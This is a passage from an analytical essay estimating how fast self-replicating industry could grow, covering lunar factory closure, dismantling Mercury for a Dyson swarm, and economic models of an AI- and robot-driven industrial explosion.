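| 95% | 200,000 tonnes | about 5,000 years | 32 years |
| 99% | 1 million tonnes | about 1,000 years | 25 years |
| 99.9% | 10 million tonnes | about 110 years | 20 years |
| 99.99% | 100 million tonnes | 26 years | 20 years |

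The industry could keep doubling every year up to a billion tonnes on the fixed supply of imports only if each new tonne contained no more than about 20 grams of them (99.998% closure). If it doubled every month, the limit would be less than 2 grams.

If the supply from Earth grows by 25% a year, the wait at 95% closure falls from 5,000 years to 32, and at 99.9% closure imports never run short. But in the 95% case, Earth would have to deliver about 10 million tonnes in the final year, a thousand times as much as in the first. The space industry would also end up growing at about the same rate as the supply, however fast its machines could copy themselves.

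An industrial explosion on Earth could make high closure in space much less important. If robot-built factories on Earth doubled the supply of parts and rockets every year, even a space industry with 50% closure could double yearly without running short. This is an inference from the model, since none of the lunar designs assumes such a supply.

The table also leaves out wear. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* counts replacements as well as growth when it calculates how much new equipment a settlement needs, and replacements require imports too. Suppose a tenth of the machinery wears out each year and its replacements contain the same share of imported parts. With 10,000 tonnes of imports a year, the industry could never exceed 2 million tonnes at 95% closure, or 100 million at 99.9%. At those sizes, replacements would use all the imports, so the industry would never reach a billion tonnes.

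### Whether closure can get high enough

Optimists reply that the parts a space factory can't make are light and valuable, so importing them is cheap. Friedman calculates that 96% closure would cut the mass sent to the Moon 25-fold. The argument is strong for a first self-expanding factory, which can import chips for years without straining launch capacity. It is weaker for a billion tonnes of industry, because importing even 0.5% of that mass would mean launching 5 million tonnes.

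They also argue that AI could redesign the machines to avoid parts that are hard to make. Ellery (2024) already takes this approach in *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines*, starting with a list of materials available on the Moon and designing the machine around them, with 3D printing for the main components. The NASA appendix likewise recommends the simplest possible parts and no more precision than each part needs. Replacing copper with aluminium shows how much a substitution can save. But simpler machines may be heavier or slower, like the early lunar-made ones in the plan by Metzger and colleagues, so a designer may have to accept a longer doubling time to get higher closure.

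Sceptics answer that modern machines depend on thousands of firms, each with its own equipment and suppliers. AI could learn what those firms know, but a lunar industry would still need machinery to do their work. Sceptics also say that nobody has demonstrated high closure, even on Earth. Project Dyson's *mass closure ratio validation*, a page on a website about planning a Dyson swarm, says that no manufacturing system has demonstrated 96% closure. Project Dyson puts the RepRap, a 3D printer that prints parts for copies of itself, at about 50%, counting only structural parts. The site is a weak authority, and its claim is too broad if whole economies count as manufacturing systems.

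Freitas and Merkle give two counterexamples. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, took in iron ore, coal and rubber and made nearly every part of a car. The factories of the United States can together make more factories. River Rouge shows high closure for cars, which is easier than closure for the furnaces and machine tools that make them. US factories do reproduce, but with millions of workers and the resources of a continent. They show that a large enough industry can make its own machinery, but not that 100 or even 100,000 tonnes of equipment could. Freitas and Merkle expect molecular manufacturing to avoid the problem of heavy chipmaking equipment, because its machines could make their own mass in seconds.

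## Calculations of dismantling Mercury and building a solar swarm

Physicists who study Dyson swarms start with the finished swarm and ask where its material and energy would come from, whereas the lunar designers started with a factory and worked out how fast it could grow. The physicists assume full manufacturing closure.

Later writers usually start from Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation. To power the launch of intergalactic probes, each carrying a 30-gram replicator, they chose a solar swarm made from Mercury. They took the idea from an unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury. The details are in their March 2013 preprint; the journal version cuts the section on launching to one paragraph.

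### How the swarm pays for itself

A sphere as wide as Mercury's orbit has an area of about 4.2 × 10²² square metres. If half of Mercury's mass became reflective surface, there would be 3.92 kilograms for every square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The obstacle is Mercury's binding energy, the energy needed to pull the planet apart against its own gravity, which is 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits that much in about 80 minutes, but people would take about three billion years to use it at the 2019 rate.

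The project therefore has to build its own power supply as it goes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- the first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface;
- collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch to Mercury as usable power;
- a tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, for instance with electromagnetic launchers, while the rest goes into refining and losses;
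- it takes five years to turn the material into collectors and put them into the right orbit;
- half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

With these numbers, one square kilometre of panels at Mercury's distance from the Sun receives 9 gigawatts and delivers 3, of which 0.3 goes into lifting material. A kilogram needs about 9 megajoules to escape the planet, so the launchers can lift 33 kilograms a second, or about a million tonnes a year. Half of this becomes collectors, about 130 square kilometres a year, but none are ready for the first five years. By year 10 the swarm covers about 670 square kilometres. Each new collector powers more launches once it arrives, so by year 15 the swarm covers about 225,000 square kilometres.

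In Armstrong and Sandberg's run of the model, the last of Mercury leaves after 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the final four years. A simple reconstruction from the listed assumptions takes about 35 years if half of the launched material becomes collectors and about 32 if all of it does, so the published figure is about right. The last material would still need its five years of processing, so the swarm would be finished after about 36 years. *How to Build a Dyson Swarm*, an account of Armstrong's 2012 lecture, gives a longer estimate, roughly fifty years.

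The model also implies a date for milestone B, although the paper does not give one. At 3.92 kilograms per square metre, 225,000 square kilometres of collectors have a mass of nearly 900 million tonnes. The project would therefore have about a billion tonnes of equipment in space after roughly 15 years, less than half the time needed for the whole swarm.

### The five-year lag is not the doubling time

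Growing from one square kilometre to 4.2 × 10¹⁶ takes about 55 doublings. Over 31 years, that is one doubling about every seven months, or every eight months if the count runs to year 36. Some people discussing the paper online have mistaken the five years of processing for the swarm's doubling time. At that rate, the swarm would double only six times in 31 years and reach 64 square kilometres, and all 55 doublings would take 275 years.

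The swarm can double in much less time than the five-year processing lag because a collector soon produces as much energy as was used to make it. Lifting and processing enough rock for one square metre of collector takes about 700 megajoules. The finished square metre delivers 3 kilowatts, so it produces that much energy in less than three days. During the five years before the first collectors made with its energy are finished, a collector can supply enough energy to make hundreds of others.

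The misreading makes the calculation look far more cautious than it is. A forecaster who expects machines to double every month, and thinks the original model used a doubling time of five years, will conclude that AI could speed the project up 60-fold. Measured from the model's actual average doubling time, the speed-up is only about sevenfold.

Armstrong and Sandberg write that the details are "not all that important", because exponential growth completes the work within a few cycles anyway. The reconstruction supports this for energy. If each collector supplied enough energy for only a tenth as much new material, the total would rise from about 35 years to nearly 60. The result is more sensitive to the lag. Cutting the lag from five years to one lowers the total to about 10 years, and doubling it to ten years raises the total to about 62.

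More seriously, the model includes the collectors but not the excavators, refineries and launchers they power. Each square kilometre of collectors supports a mine that ships a million tonnes a year, so the mining equipment also has to double about every seven months. Among the engineering designs, only Lackner and Wendt's desert robots grow that fast. If the equipment doubled every two calendar years, as the NASA team assumed for its lunar factory, the 55 doublings would take 110 years however much energy was available.

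### Later estimates

Jordan Stone, an astrobiologist at Imperial College London, has given the most explicit revision. He thinks a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years to build, and that construction could start between 2035 and 2060, using material from asteroids instead of Mercury. The range comes largely from his own version of the 2013 model, in which he varied the source of material, the distance from the Sun, the cost of refining and the time it takes to make each collector. He calls the range a subjective opinion, and nobody else can check it because he has not published the model. He has held it back partly because he is unsure whether it would be dangerous to show that swarms are easier to build than people think.

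Stone's dates put the finished swarm between 2055 and 2120. He ties the starting date mainly to when AGI or transformative AI arrives, so the 25-year spread in that date is not an estimate of the delay after AI. In his illustrative story, transformative AI arrives in 2030, and then lunar bases and an asteroid-mining industry have to develop before one of the mining companies starts building a swarm.

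Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster formerly at OpenAI who posts as kokotajlod, asked him to justify the range, then replied to the explanation with his own calculation. A colony of a billion kilograms would have to grow by about 14 powers of ten to match Mercury's mass, which would take about four years if it doubled every month. The arithmetic is right, since 14 powers of ten are 46.5 doublings. But the calculation starts with a colony of a million tonnes already at work, a thousand times the mass of the 1,000-tonne seed used earlier for illustration. Growing the colony from 1,000 tonnes would add only ten months at the same pace. Kokotajlo assumed the monthly doubling and noted that he had ignored limits such as getting rid of heat.

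Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, proposed a Mars-based swarm with a much smaller goal, matching the 18.35 terawatts that people used in 2019. Smith, then an undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh, calculated that construction could start by 2040 and that 5.5 billion satellites could meet this goal within fifty years of that start. Factories on Mars would build the satellites, and electromagnetic launchers would put them into orbit at an average of 3.5 a second over the fifty years.

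Smith chose Mars because it is easier to reach. A spacecraft must change its speed by 12.58 kilometres a second to enter orbit around Mercury, but by only 2.83 at Mars, where the thin atmosphere also helps to slow landers. Electronics would not have to survive daytime temperatures of around 450°C. On the other hand, sunlight at Mars is about 15 times weaker than at Mercury, and good opportunities to send equipment there come only every 2.1 years. (Smith gives a factor of 23, because his table of planets puts Mars about a quarter too far from the Sun.)

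The abstract gives the swarm's efficiency as 0.74 to 2.77% of the Sun's output. This is probably the share of the sunlight hitting the satellites that reaches users as power. It cannot be the share of the Sun's output that the swarm captures, because 0.74% of that output is about 150 billion times the power that Smith wanted. If the figure is the satellites' conversion efficiency, each satellite would need roughly 200 to 800 square metres of collector. At one kilogram per square metre, the whole swarm would have a mass of 1 to 4 billion tonnes, so the paper's fifty years is an estimate for milestone B, not C. It should therefore be compared with the 15 years that the Mercury loop needs to reach a similar size.

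| Estimate | Counted from | Endpoint | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sandberg | One square kilometre of panels working on Mercury | All of Mercury launched | 31 years |
| Stone | Start of construction | Full swarm | 20 to 60 years |
| Kokotajlo | A million-tonne colony already doubling monthly | Mercury dismantled | about 4 years |
| Smith | Start of construction at Mars | World power use in 2019 | 50 years |

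The table excludes a figure of 174 years for dismantling Mercury. Felton (2024), in *Humanity Could Make Our Own Dyson Swarm*, writes that the job could take that long "according to Forbes". The figure comes from a 2012 article by the Forbes writer Alex Knapp, who had help from the astronomer Phil Plait. Knapp was responding to the futurist George Dvorsky, who had popularised Armstrong's idea. According to Energy Matters' *Destroying Mercury And Venus For Limitless Solar Power*, Dvorsky thought that work could start in 25 to 50 years and that the first phase would take a few decades.

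Two accounts from outside Forbes, Boyle's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* and *why we won't build a dyson sphere soon* (2012), describe Knapp's 174 years as the time a swarm would need to recover the energy used to take Mercury apart. Somebody later mistook this figure for the construction time.

Knapp's figure of 174 years looks wrong even as a payback time. Plait put the energy needed at 2 × 10³⁰ joules, which a swarm that caught all the Sun's light would recover in about 90 minutes. A swarm would take 174 years if it collected about a millionth of the Sun's output, so Knapp may have made a unit error. Vice's *Forget Wimpy Plans and NIMBYs* repeats another of his figures, that the project's earliest stage would take 120 trillion years to produce the energy. That is about right for a small array working alone, but it leaves out the growth the plan depends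 on.

*why we won't build a dyson sphere soon* accepts that growth answers Knapp's objection but argues that most of the energy would be lost on the way to its users. Its example is sending power to Earth, which the Mercury loop does not involve. But collectors spread around Mercury's orbit would still have to beam power to Mercury from as far as 116 million kilometres away, and a third of the sunlight is an optimistic estimate of how much they could deliver over such distances.

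### Waste heat

Armstrong and Sandberg hardly discuss the problem of waste heat in the last few years of the schedule, though they do wonder how to cool the planet's core. Since only a tenth of the power lifts material, taking Mercury apart uses ten times its binding energy. Nearly all of this energy arrives in the last four years, at an average of about 1.4 × 10²³ watts. If the nine-tenths not used for lifting turned into heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 K to radiate it away, compared with about 5,800 K at the surface of the Sun.

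A limit on temperature is therefore a limit on speed. The minimum time follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which gives the power that a hot surface radiates:

minimum time = waste heat ÷ (σ × surface area × temperature⁴)

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴. At 1,000 K, Mercury's whole surface radiates about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ watts. If the waste heat equalled the binding energy, it would take about 13,000 years to leave.

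This calculation assumes that the equipment on Mercury wastes one joule as heat for every joule that goes into lifting material. The lifting energy itself leaves with the material. The calculation also treats the surface as a perfect radiator that stays at its present size, and ignores the sunlight Mercury absorbs, which would take up only about 4% of the surface's capacity to radiate heat at 1,000 K. The planet's shrinking matters more, since it would make the time two-thirds longer if Mercury stayed round and equally dense as it lost material.

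A blog post, *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, makes the same calculation with the same one-to-one assumption, which it calls more generous than the original. It concludes that heat would begin to limit the work after about two decades and that the job would take "decades to millennia longer" than 31 years. The table gives the times for four temperatures, first under the one-to-one assumption and then assuming all nine-tenths of the power ends up as heat on the planet.

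| Surface temperature | Waste heat equal to the binding energy | Waste heat nine times the binding energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 13,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 2,000 K (rock and iron melt at about this point) | 840 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K (most of the planet's material boils) | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K (the most heat-resistant solids melt) | 53 years | 470 years |

The top row is already generous, because solar panels and electronics fail well below 1,000 K. So the 31-year schedule cannot work as written. The objection does not apply to milestone B, however, because in year 15 the collectors would deliver less than a thousandth of the power that a surface at 1,000 K can radiate. Even at that limit, the launchers could launch about 470 million tonnes a second if they wasted one joule as heat for each joule spent on lifting.

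Refining the material in orbit would keep the heat from refining off the surface, and Armstrong and Sandberg mention an orbital factory. The power receivers and launchers would still waste some energy on the ground. To clear the whole planet in 31 years with the surface at 1,000 K, they could waste only about one joule for every 430 they put into lifting. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* suggests tossing rock a few hundred metres up instead, where a heavy satellite would scoop it up at orbital speed and carry the heat away. Nobody has worked out how large the scoop must be to survive the impact.

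Storing the heat inside Mercury would not help much. Warming the entire planet by 1,000 K would absorb less than a tenth of the binding energy, and rock conducts heat so slowly that the interior would stay cool while the surface melted.

Asteroids avoid most of the heat problem, as Kokotajlo suggested in his reply. Binding energy rises with the fifth power of a body's radius but surface area only with the square, so small bodies have far more surface to radiate each joule. With the same assumptions as for Mercury at 1,000 K, Ceres, the largest asteroid, could radiate away the heat from its dismantling in about 15 years, and a body 100 kilometres across could do so in about a week. Refining would then produce most of the heat, but the refineries could be far apart. But sunlight in the asteroid belt is around 50 times weaker than at Mercury, and the whole belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's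 mass.

That mass is enough only if the collectors are much lighter, which is also the best way to reduce the heat on Mercury. The original calculation got half a millimetre of iron by spreading the available material over the whole swarm, but the same preprint gives the most likely design as a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts. Iron film that thin has a mass of about 8 grams per square metre, 500 times less than the half-millimetre sheet. If half of the rock was usable, a complete swarm would need about 0.2% of Mercury, or a little over a quarter of the asteroid belt, not counting the struts. Mercury could then radiate away the waste heat at 1,000 K in about 45 years, or in less than five for a swarm that caught a tenth of the sunlight.

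Space agencies have flown solar sails made of plastic film about as light as this, but a sail mainly reflects light. A collector also needs equipment to turn light into power and transmit it, which could easily outweigh the film. At one kilogram per square metre, the figure used earlier to illustrate milestone C, a swarm that caught a tenth of the sunlight would keep Mercury at 1,000 K for nearly 600 years.

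### Before the first square kilometre

Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation shows that known physics allows people to build a swarm within decades of the first working array if the collectors are light or the material comes from small bodies. It does not cover inventing that array and its supporting machines, or getting them running on Mercury.

They argue that this first step is within reach, since a major government could already set up "a small mining operation on Mercury" at great cost. But the operation in their model launches a million tonnes a year, hundreds of times the mass that all the world's rockets now put into orbit around Earth. The panels alone would have a mass of about 3,900 tonnes if they were as light as the later collectors, and the mines, refineries and launchers would add to that.

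No spacecraft has made a controlled landing on Mercury. BepiColombo, a European and Japanese probe that left Earth in 2018, needed nine flybys of planets to slow down enough to enter orbit. Smith gave its planned journey as seven years, but thruster trouble has since delayed its arrival to November 2026. A more powerful rocket could shorten the trip, but a project that had to test equipment on Mercury, redesign it and send a new version would still spend years on each round unless it could make the replacements there.

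AI engineers might need far fewer rounds of testing than human engineers, and could do much of it on Earth or the Moon. None of these calculations estimates how many years that would save. If it took ten years after transformative AI to get the first square kilometre working, the loop would reach milestone B about 25 years after transformative AI.

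## Economic models of robots that build robots

The lunar factories and the Mercury swarm exist only as designs, but economic models can use data from working factories. Government statistics record how much equipment each industry owns and how much it produces in a year. Researchers have used these figures to estimate how fast industry on Earth could grow if AI and robots did all the work, and the two main estimates put the doubling time at about a year. Neither estimate includes space, so applying either to the Moon or the asteroids is an inference.

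### Directing workers, then replacing them

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They call it a rough research note and say they have limited confidence in its methods and conclusions.

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical production to speed up later than AI research, partly because much less data exists on physical tasks than on office work. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, using data from cameras and microphones the workers wear to advise each of them and to reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that people moving from office jobs to manual work would double output again. Multiplying these factors gives twelve, which they round to about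 ten.

A tenfold gain looks high. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder's series of technical posts, reports that a US factory more productive than 90% of its industry makes about 50% more from the same inputs than the average factory. Only about a third of the differences in productivity come from things AI could fix, such as poor management. Ten times the output would also need far more material and machinery. Even a tenfold gain would come only once, and the Moon has no workers to direct, so the gain would help a space industry only by getting rockets and seed factories built sooner on Earth.

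In the second stage, robots take over physical work, including making robots. A network of factories makes the parts for the machines that make the parts, and the network as a whole grows without any single robot having to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the network's doubling time from when AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, assuming machinery no better than today's.

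### Two estimates of the first doubling

Their main method compares the value of a factory's equipment with the value it adds each year:

doubling time ≈ value of equipment ÷ value added per year

For US manufacturing in 2022, Davidson and Hadshar give $5.4 billion of physical capital and $2.6 billion of value added. Both figures should be in trillions, since the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts all privately owned equipment and structures in the United States at about $27 trillion. The mistake does not affect the ratio, which gives a doubling time of about two years. (Their summary table also prints the formula upside down, but the calculation uses it correctly.)

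They then adjust the two-year doubling time. Factories often take more than a year to build, and the formula ignores the cost of labour, but they expect the gain from robots working through the night to outweigh the labour cost. Better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is roughly a year or less.

The formula leaves out the output of machines added during the two years, which lengthens the estimate. If new machines start work at once, the same figures give about 1.4 years. But the formula also leaves out wear and counts only factory equipment, although a growing industry needs more mines and power stations too, and both omissions shorten the estimate.

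Their other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would do three times as much, and skilled direction by AI would double that, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar think this doubling time is too short. The price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory, because the owner spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each factory would have to pay for itself within a year. Factories also take a year or two to build, and building them in weeks would be very expensive. These corrections raise the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. Free AI labour might halve the cost of making a robot, which would bring the estimate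 back to about a year.

Using the same method with a $30,000 robot and a wage of $30 an hour, Binder gets a payback time of six weeks. The gap between six weeks and five months matters less than it seems, because a robot cannot work without a factory, electricity and steel, which all take longer to pay for themselves. Davidson and Hadshar themselves put less weight on this method. The main text of their note gives an initial doubling time on the order of a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years".

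### Growth that speeds up

If robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate of the robot population doubles. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how soon this would happen using experience curves, which show how far the cost of a product falls as people make more of it. For the economy as a whole, cost halves after production has doubled about three times. Computer hardware and similar products need 1 to 2.5 doublings, and energy technologies need 2 to 10. Computer chips, a well-known outlier, have needed only a fifth of a doubling. From these figures, Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

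The table applies their rule to the 20 doublings that take a 1,000-tonne seed to a billion tonnes, starting with a doubling time of one year. In the last column, the doubling time cannot fall below a month.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time for 20 doublings | Length of the last doubling | Time with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never doubles | 20 years | 1 year | 20 years |
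| Five | 9.4 years | 6.5 weeks | 9.4 years |
| Three | 5.9 years | 6 days | 6.3 years |
| One | 2 years | 1 minute | 3.2 years |

If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three take a year each and the next three take six months each. Those six doublings take 4.5 of the 5.9 years. A forecaster who uses this rule therefore needs good evidence about the first few doublings, but even a large error in the fastest speed that machines could reach would change the forecast little.

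The fastest version of the rule breaks down well before the twentieth doubling, and the slower versions may be poor guides to a whole economy. An experience curve usually describes one product, but robots depend on mines, buildings and power lines. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that whichever of these improves slowest could hold back the rest. However, large numbers of AI researchers might improve the machines without waiting for production to double.

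### An economy that makes its own workers

Binder includes every industry, which brings in the missing mines and power stations. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For example, they show how much ore, electricity and machining aluminium smelters buy. The latest full set covers 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was correct to within a couple of percentage points.

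An economy with a single product shows how the tables lead to a growth rate. Suppose that making $100 worth of machines a year takes a stock of machines worth $80. Parts and materials use up $40 of the output, and replacing worn-out machines takes another $8. If nobody consumes anything, $52 is left to add to the stock of $80, which gives a growth rate of 0.65 a year and a doubling time of about 13 months. (The new machines start work immediately, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate.)

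With hundreds of industries, the same balance has to hold for each product:

output = inputs used up + replacements + growth rate × equipment needed

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the highest rate at which all industries in an economy can grow together without any product running short. Today's economy grows far more slowly than this because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and extra factories would have no one to staff them. In Binder's model, the economy also builds the robots and computer chips that do the work, so the supply of human workers no longer limits growth.

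Binder finds that such an economy could double its output roughly every year with 2017 production methods. Output would still double in well under two years with construction delays, and every 20 months if the economy reinvested only half of it. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical version, models 398 industries and adds the obstacles one at a time. The doubling times below follow from its growth rates.

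| Assumption added at each step | Today's working hours | Round the clock, with maintenance | Every hour, no downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Robots and chips replace workers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.55 years |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
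| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years in factories that work round the clock. Cost therefore matters more than Binder suggests, since his essay says such an increase would not affect growth significantly. Growth would still be fast, but doubling every year depends on fairly cheap robots and computing.

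Other changes would speed up growth. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder redesigns production for an economy without human workers, using only methods that exist or have existed. Firms would no longer need offices or drivers' cabs, and they could build cheap equipment that wears out quickly, because a machine designed to last 30 years would spend most of its life as a tiny part of a much larger economy. Some industries could return to the methods of 1947, which used more labour but less machinery per tonne of output. With these changes, his central estimate of the doubling time is four to eight months, before allowing for consumption.

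All these rates apply only after the economy has changed what it makes. Machinery is about 1% of US output today but would be about 17% in the fastest-growing economy, and the machine tools needed to make more machinery are scarce at first. Binder therefore expects the first doubling of total production to take several years. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

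He also considers tasks that robots cannot do. If people still had to handle one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. This argument is weaker for space, where only remote operators on Earth and a few astronauts could do the remaining tasks.

Binder's result fits the wider theory. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed models of economies in which machines do essentially all work, and concluded that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, even without automated research. Most economists nevertheless expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats this as a disagreement about technology, since a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation will not happen. (Slow diffusion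 of working technology is a separate objection.)

A maximum growth rate doesn't show how fast growth is likely to be. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The agreement between the two estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting their main method.

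### How fast robot production grows now

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière 2026, Epoch AI) compiles production figures for several types of robot. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months. They also made about 570,000 robotic arms, a much older product, with production doubling only every eight years. Across all the robot types in the study, production doubled about every three years on average. The humanoid trend is the least reliable, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

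Denain and Rivière looked at weapons production in the Second World War and the war in Ukraine, among other cases, to estimate how much a sudden rise in demand could speed this up. In the closest comparisons, the factor by which production grew each year rose 1.4 to 2.2 times. A similar jump would give arms, drones and wheeled robots doubling times of 10 to 16 months. So a doubling time of about a year is plausible for some kinds of robot even when people do the work, at least for a few years.

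Components set a tighter limit. A humanoid has 20 to 40 precision reducers, compact gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Manufacturers make about three million planetary reducers, one of the main types, each year, and each humanoid needs about six. If all of them went into humanoids, manufacturers could build 500,000 a year, about 30 times as many as in 2025. Denain and Rivière think that suppliers could expand output 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand jumped. If the jump came at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

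These figures are lower than Binder's tens of millions, but they describe an earlier phase. Denain and Rivière mostly set aside robots that help to build robots, and they assume that people manage the expansion. But their study shows a weakness in the input-output method. Binder's tables do not show a shortage of precision reducers, because they group these parts with other industrial gears. Each of the 402 industries includes many products, and a shortage of any one could delay the rest.

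### What changes in space

The same weakness matters more for a new industry on the Moon. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the maximum growth rate also applies to an economy built from scratch, provided it has the right industries in the right proportions. The equations set no minimum size for that economy. US industry uses about $34 trillion of capital, including public infrastructure. Under these equations, a copy with only $34 million of capital would grow just as fast, even though a single advanced chip factory costs more than $10 billion.

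A lunar industry would therefore start without most of its suppliers and would have to import what they make. The economy in Binder's model imports nothing, so the import limits described earlier do not apply to it, but its fast growth could ease those limits for an industry in space.

Ore is another difference. Mining is only about 1% of US output, so even large increases in its cost do little to slow Binder's economy. But *The AI Industrial Explosion* also describes a barrier at about 0.1% copper, below which the copper atoms sit inside ordinary silicate minerals and take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy to extract. The NASA team's figures for copper wire imply that lunar soil contains about 14 parts per million of copper, roughly 70 times below that barrier. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that getting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock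 would cost more than the entire economy. Iron, aluminium and silicon have no such barrier, so a lunar industry would have to build almost everything from them and import small amounts of the rest.

The fastest growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* also rely on fossil fuels. The doubling time rises from 0.9 years to about 1.5 years with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, and to 1.4 years with nuclear power. The solar and nuclear figures are better starting points for space, where energy could be either a handicap or an advantage depending on the industry's location. Four hours of storage would not last through a two-week lunar night, but a panel in constant sunlight would produce roughly five times as much energy a year as the same panel on Earth.

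Machines may wear out faster because of dust, radiation and extreme temperatures. In the input-output model, extra wear is subtracted directly from the growth rate. If an additional 10% of the equipment wore out each year, the solar-powered economy's growth rate would fall from 0.45 to 0.35, and its doubling time would rise from 1.5 to 2 years. Saving material by using short-lived equipment would also be harder if the replacements contained imported parts.

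Transport adds delays. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a simple equation to show how a delay between making equipment and putting it to work slows growth:

growth rate = growth rate without delay × e^(−growth rate × delay)

If machines that would otherwise double in number every year each had to travel for two years before starting work, they would double every two years instead. Machines that built copies 12 times faster would double every month without the trip, but every eight months with it. The five-year processing lag slows the Mercury swarm in the same way.

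These delays matter most when equipment has to move between distant sites, such as asteroids. A lunar factory that builds its next section alongside the first avoids them, and planners on Earth can send imported parts in advance. A mistake in an order could still cause a long delay on Mars, where the replacement might have to wait for the next good launch opportunity.

Adding a one-year delay to the solar-powered economy with the extra wear gives a rough idea of their combined effect. The doubling time becomes about 2.6 years, close to the two years in the NASA design, and 20 doublings take about 52 years. If the machines improved at the three-doubling rate but the delay stayed at a year, the total would be about 21 years. The wear and delay are illustrative, and both totals exclude the time before the seed starts working.

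### Whether industry would need space

An economy that can double every year on Earth may have no reason to expand into space for some time. A contributor to *Solar system colonisation might not be driven by economics* estimates that energy use could double about ten more times before people were using most of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The contributor also notes that matter and energy are spread thinly in space, and that collecting them would pay only if access became cheap and machines did the work. Binder finds that Earth has enough minerals for economies far larger than today's, so shortages would not force the move soon either.

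Ten doublings is a reasonable figure. People now use about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which would allow 13 doublings if they could use all of it, and panels waste most of the light and cannot cover everything. At the current pace of one doubling every few decades, this room would last for centuries. In an industrial explosion it would last for far less time:

- At one doubling a year, people would use it up in 10 years.
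- If the first two doublings took six years in total, as Binder estimates for electricity, it would last 14 years.
- If growth sped up after every three doublings, it would last between five and six years.

Heat could become a problem earlier. If the energy came from nuclear reactors, after ten doublings they would release about 40 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, more than ten times the warming effect of the greenhouse gases people have added. So the argument explains why space might receive little investment in the first years after AGI, but it can't support a delay of centuries if the growth models are right.

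It also applies mainly to milestone B. A first self-expanding factory of 1,000 tonnes would be a tiny expense for an economy that had doubled a few times, and a government or company might build one long before needing the energy or metal.

Competition is the most likely reason to expand into space early. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argues that a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would dominate economically, and that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by taking resources in space. Davidson is writing about leaders, but his reasoning also gives a country that is behind on Earth a motive to go first. If both economies double every year, the one behind never catches up on Earth, but in space no country has a head start.

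Being behind on Earth would not rule this out. A country with a two-year lead has four times the production of its rival, as Binder notes, and could land a seed four times as large. Four times is two doublings, so with a one-year doubling time the rival could make up the difference by landing its own seed two years earlier. A small country could also run out of room at home much sooner than the world as a whole. If the Netherlands covered all its land with solar panels, they would supply roughly eight times the energy it uses now, enough for three doublings.

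The benefit of going first depends on whether the first arrival could keep later ones out. A reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* commented that whoever starts a Dyson swarm first would have a high chance of a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate the world), unless AGI had already settled the matter. Another reader was unsure whether settling the solar system has any first-mover advantage of its own. Davidson also leaves the question open. If countries could claim space only in proportion to their economies, a lagging country would gain little by hurrying, and the leader could wait until Earth began to fill up.

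## Estimates that assume molecular manufacturing

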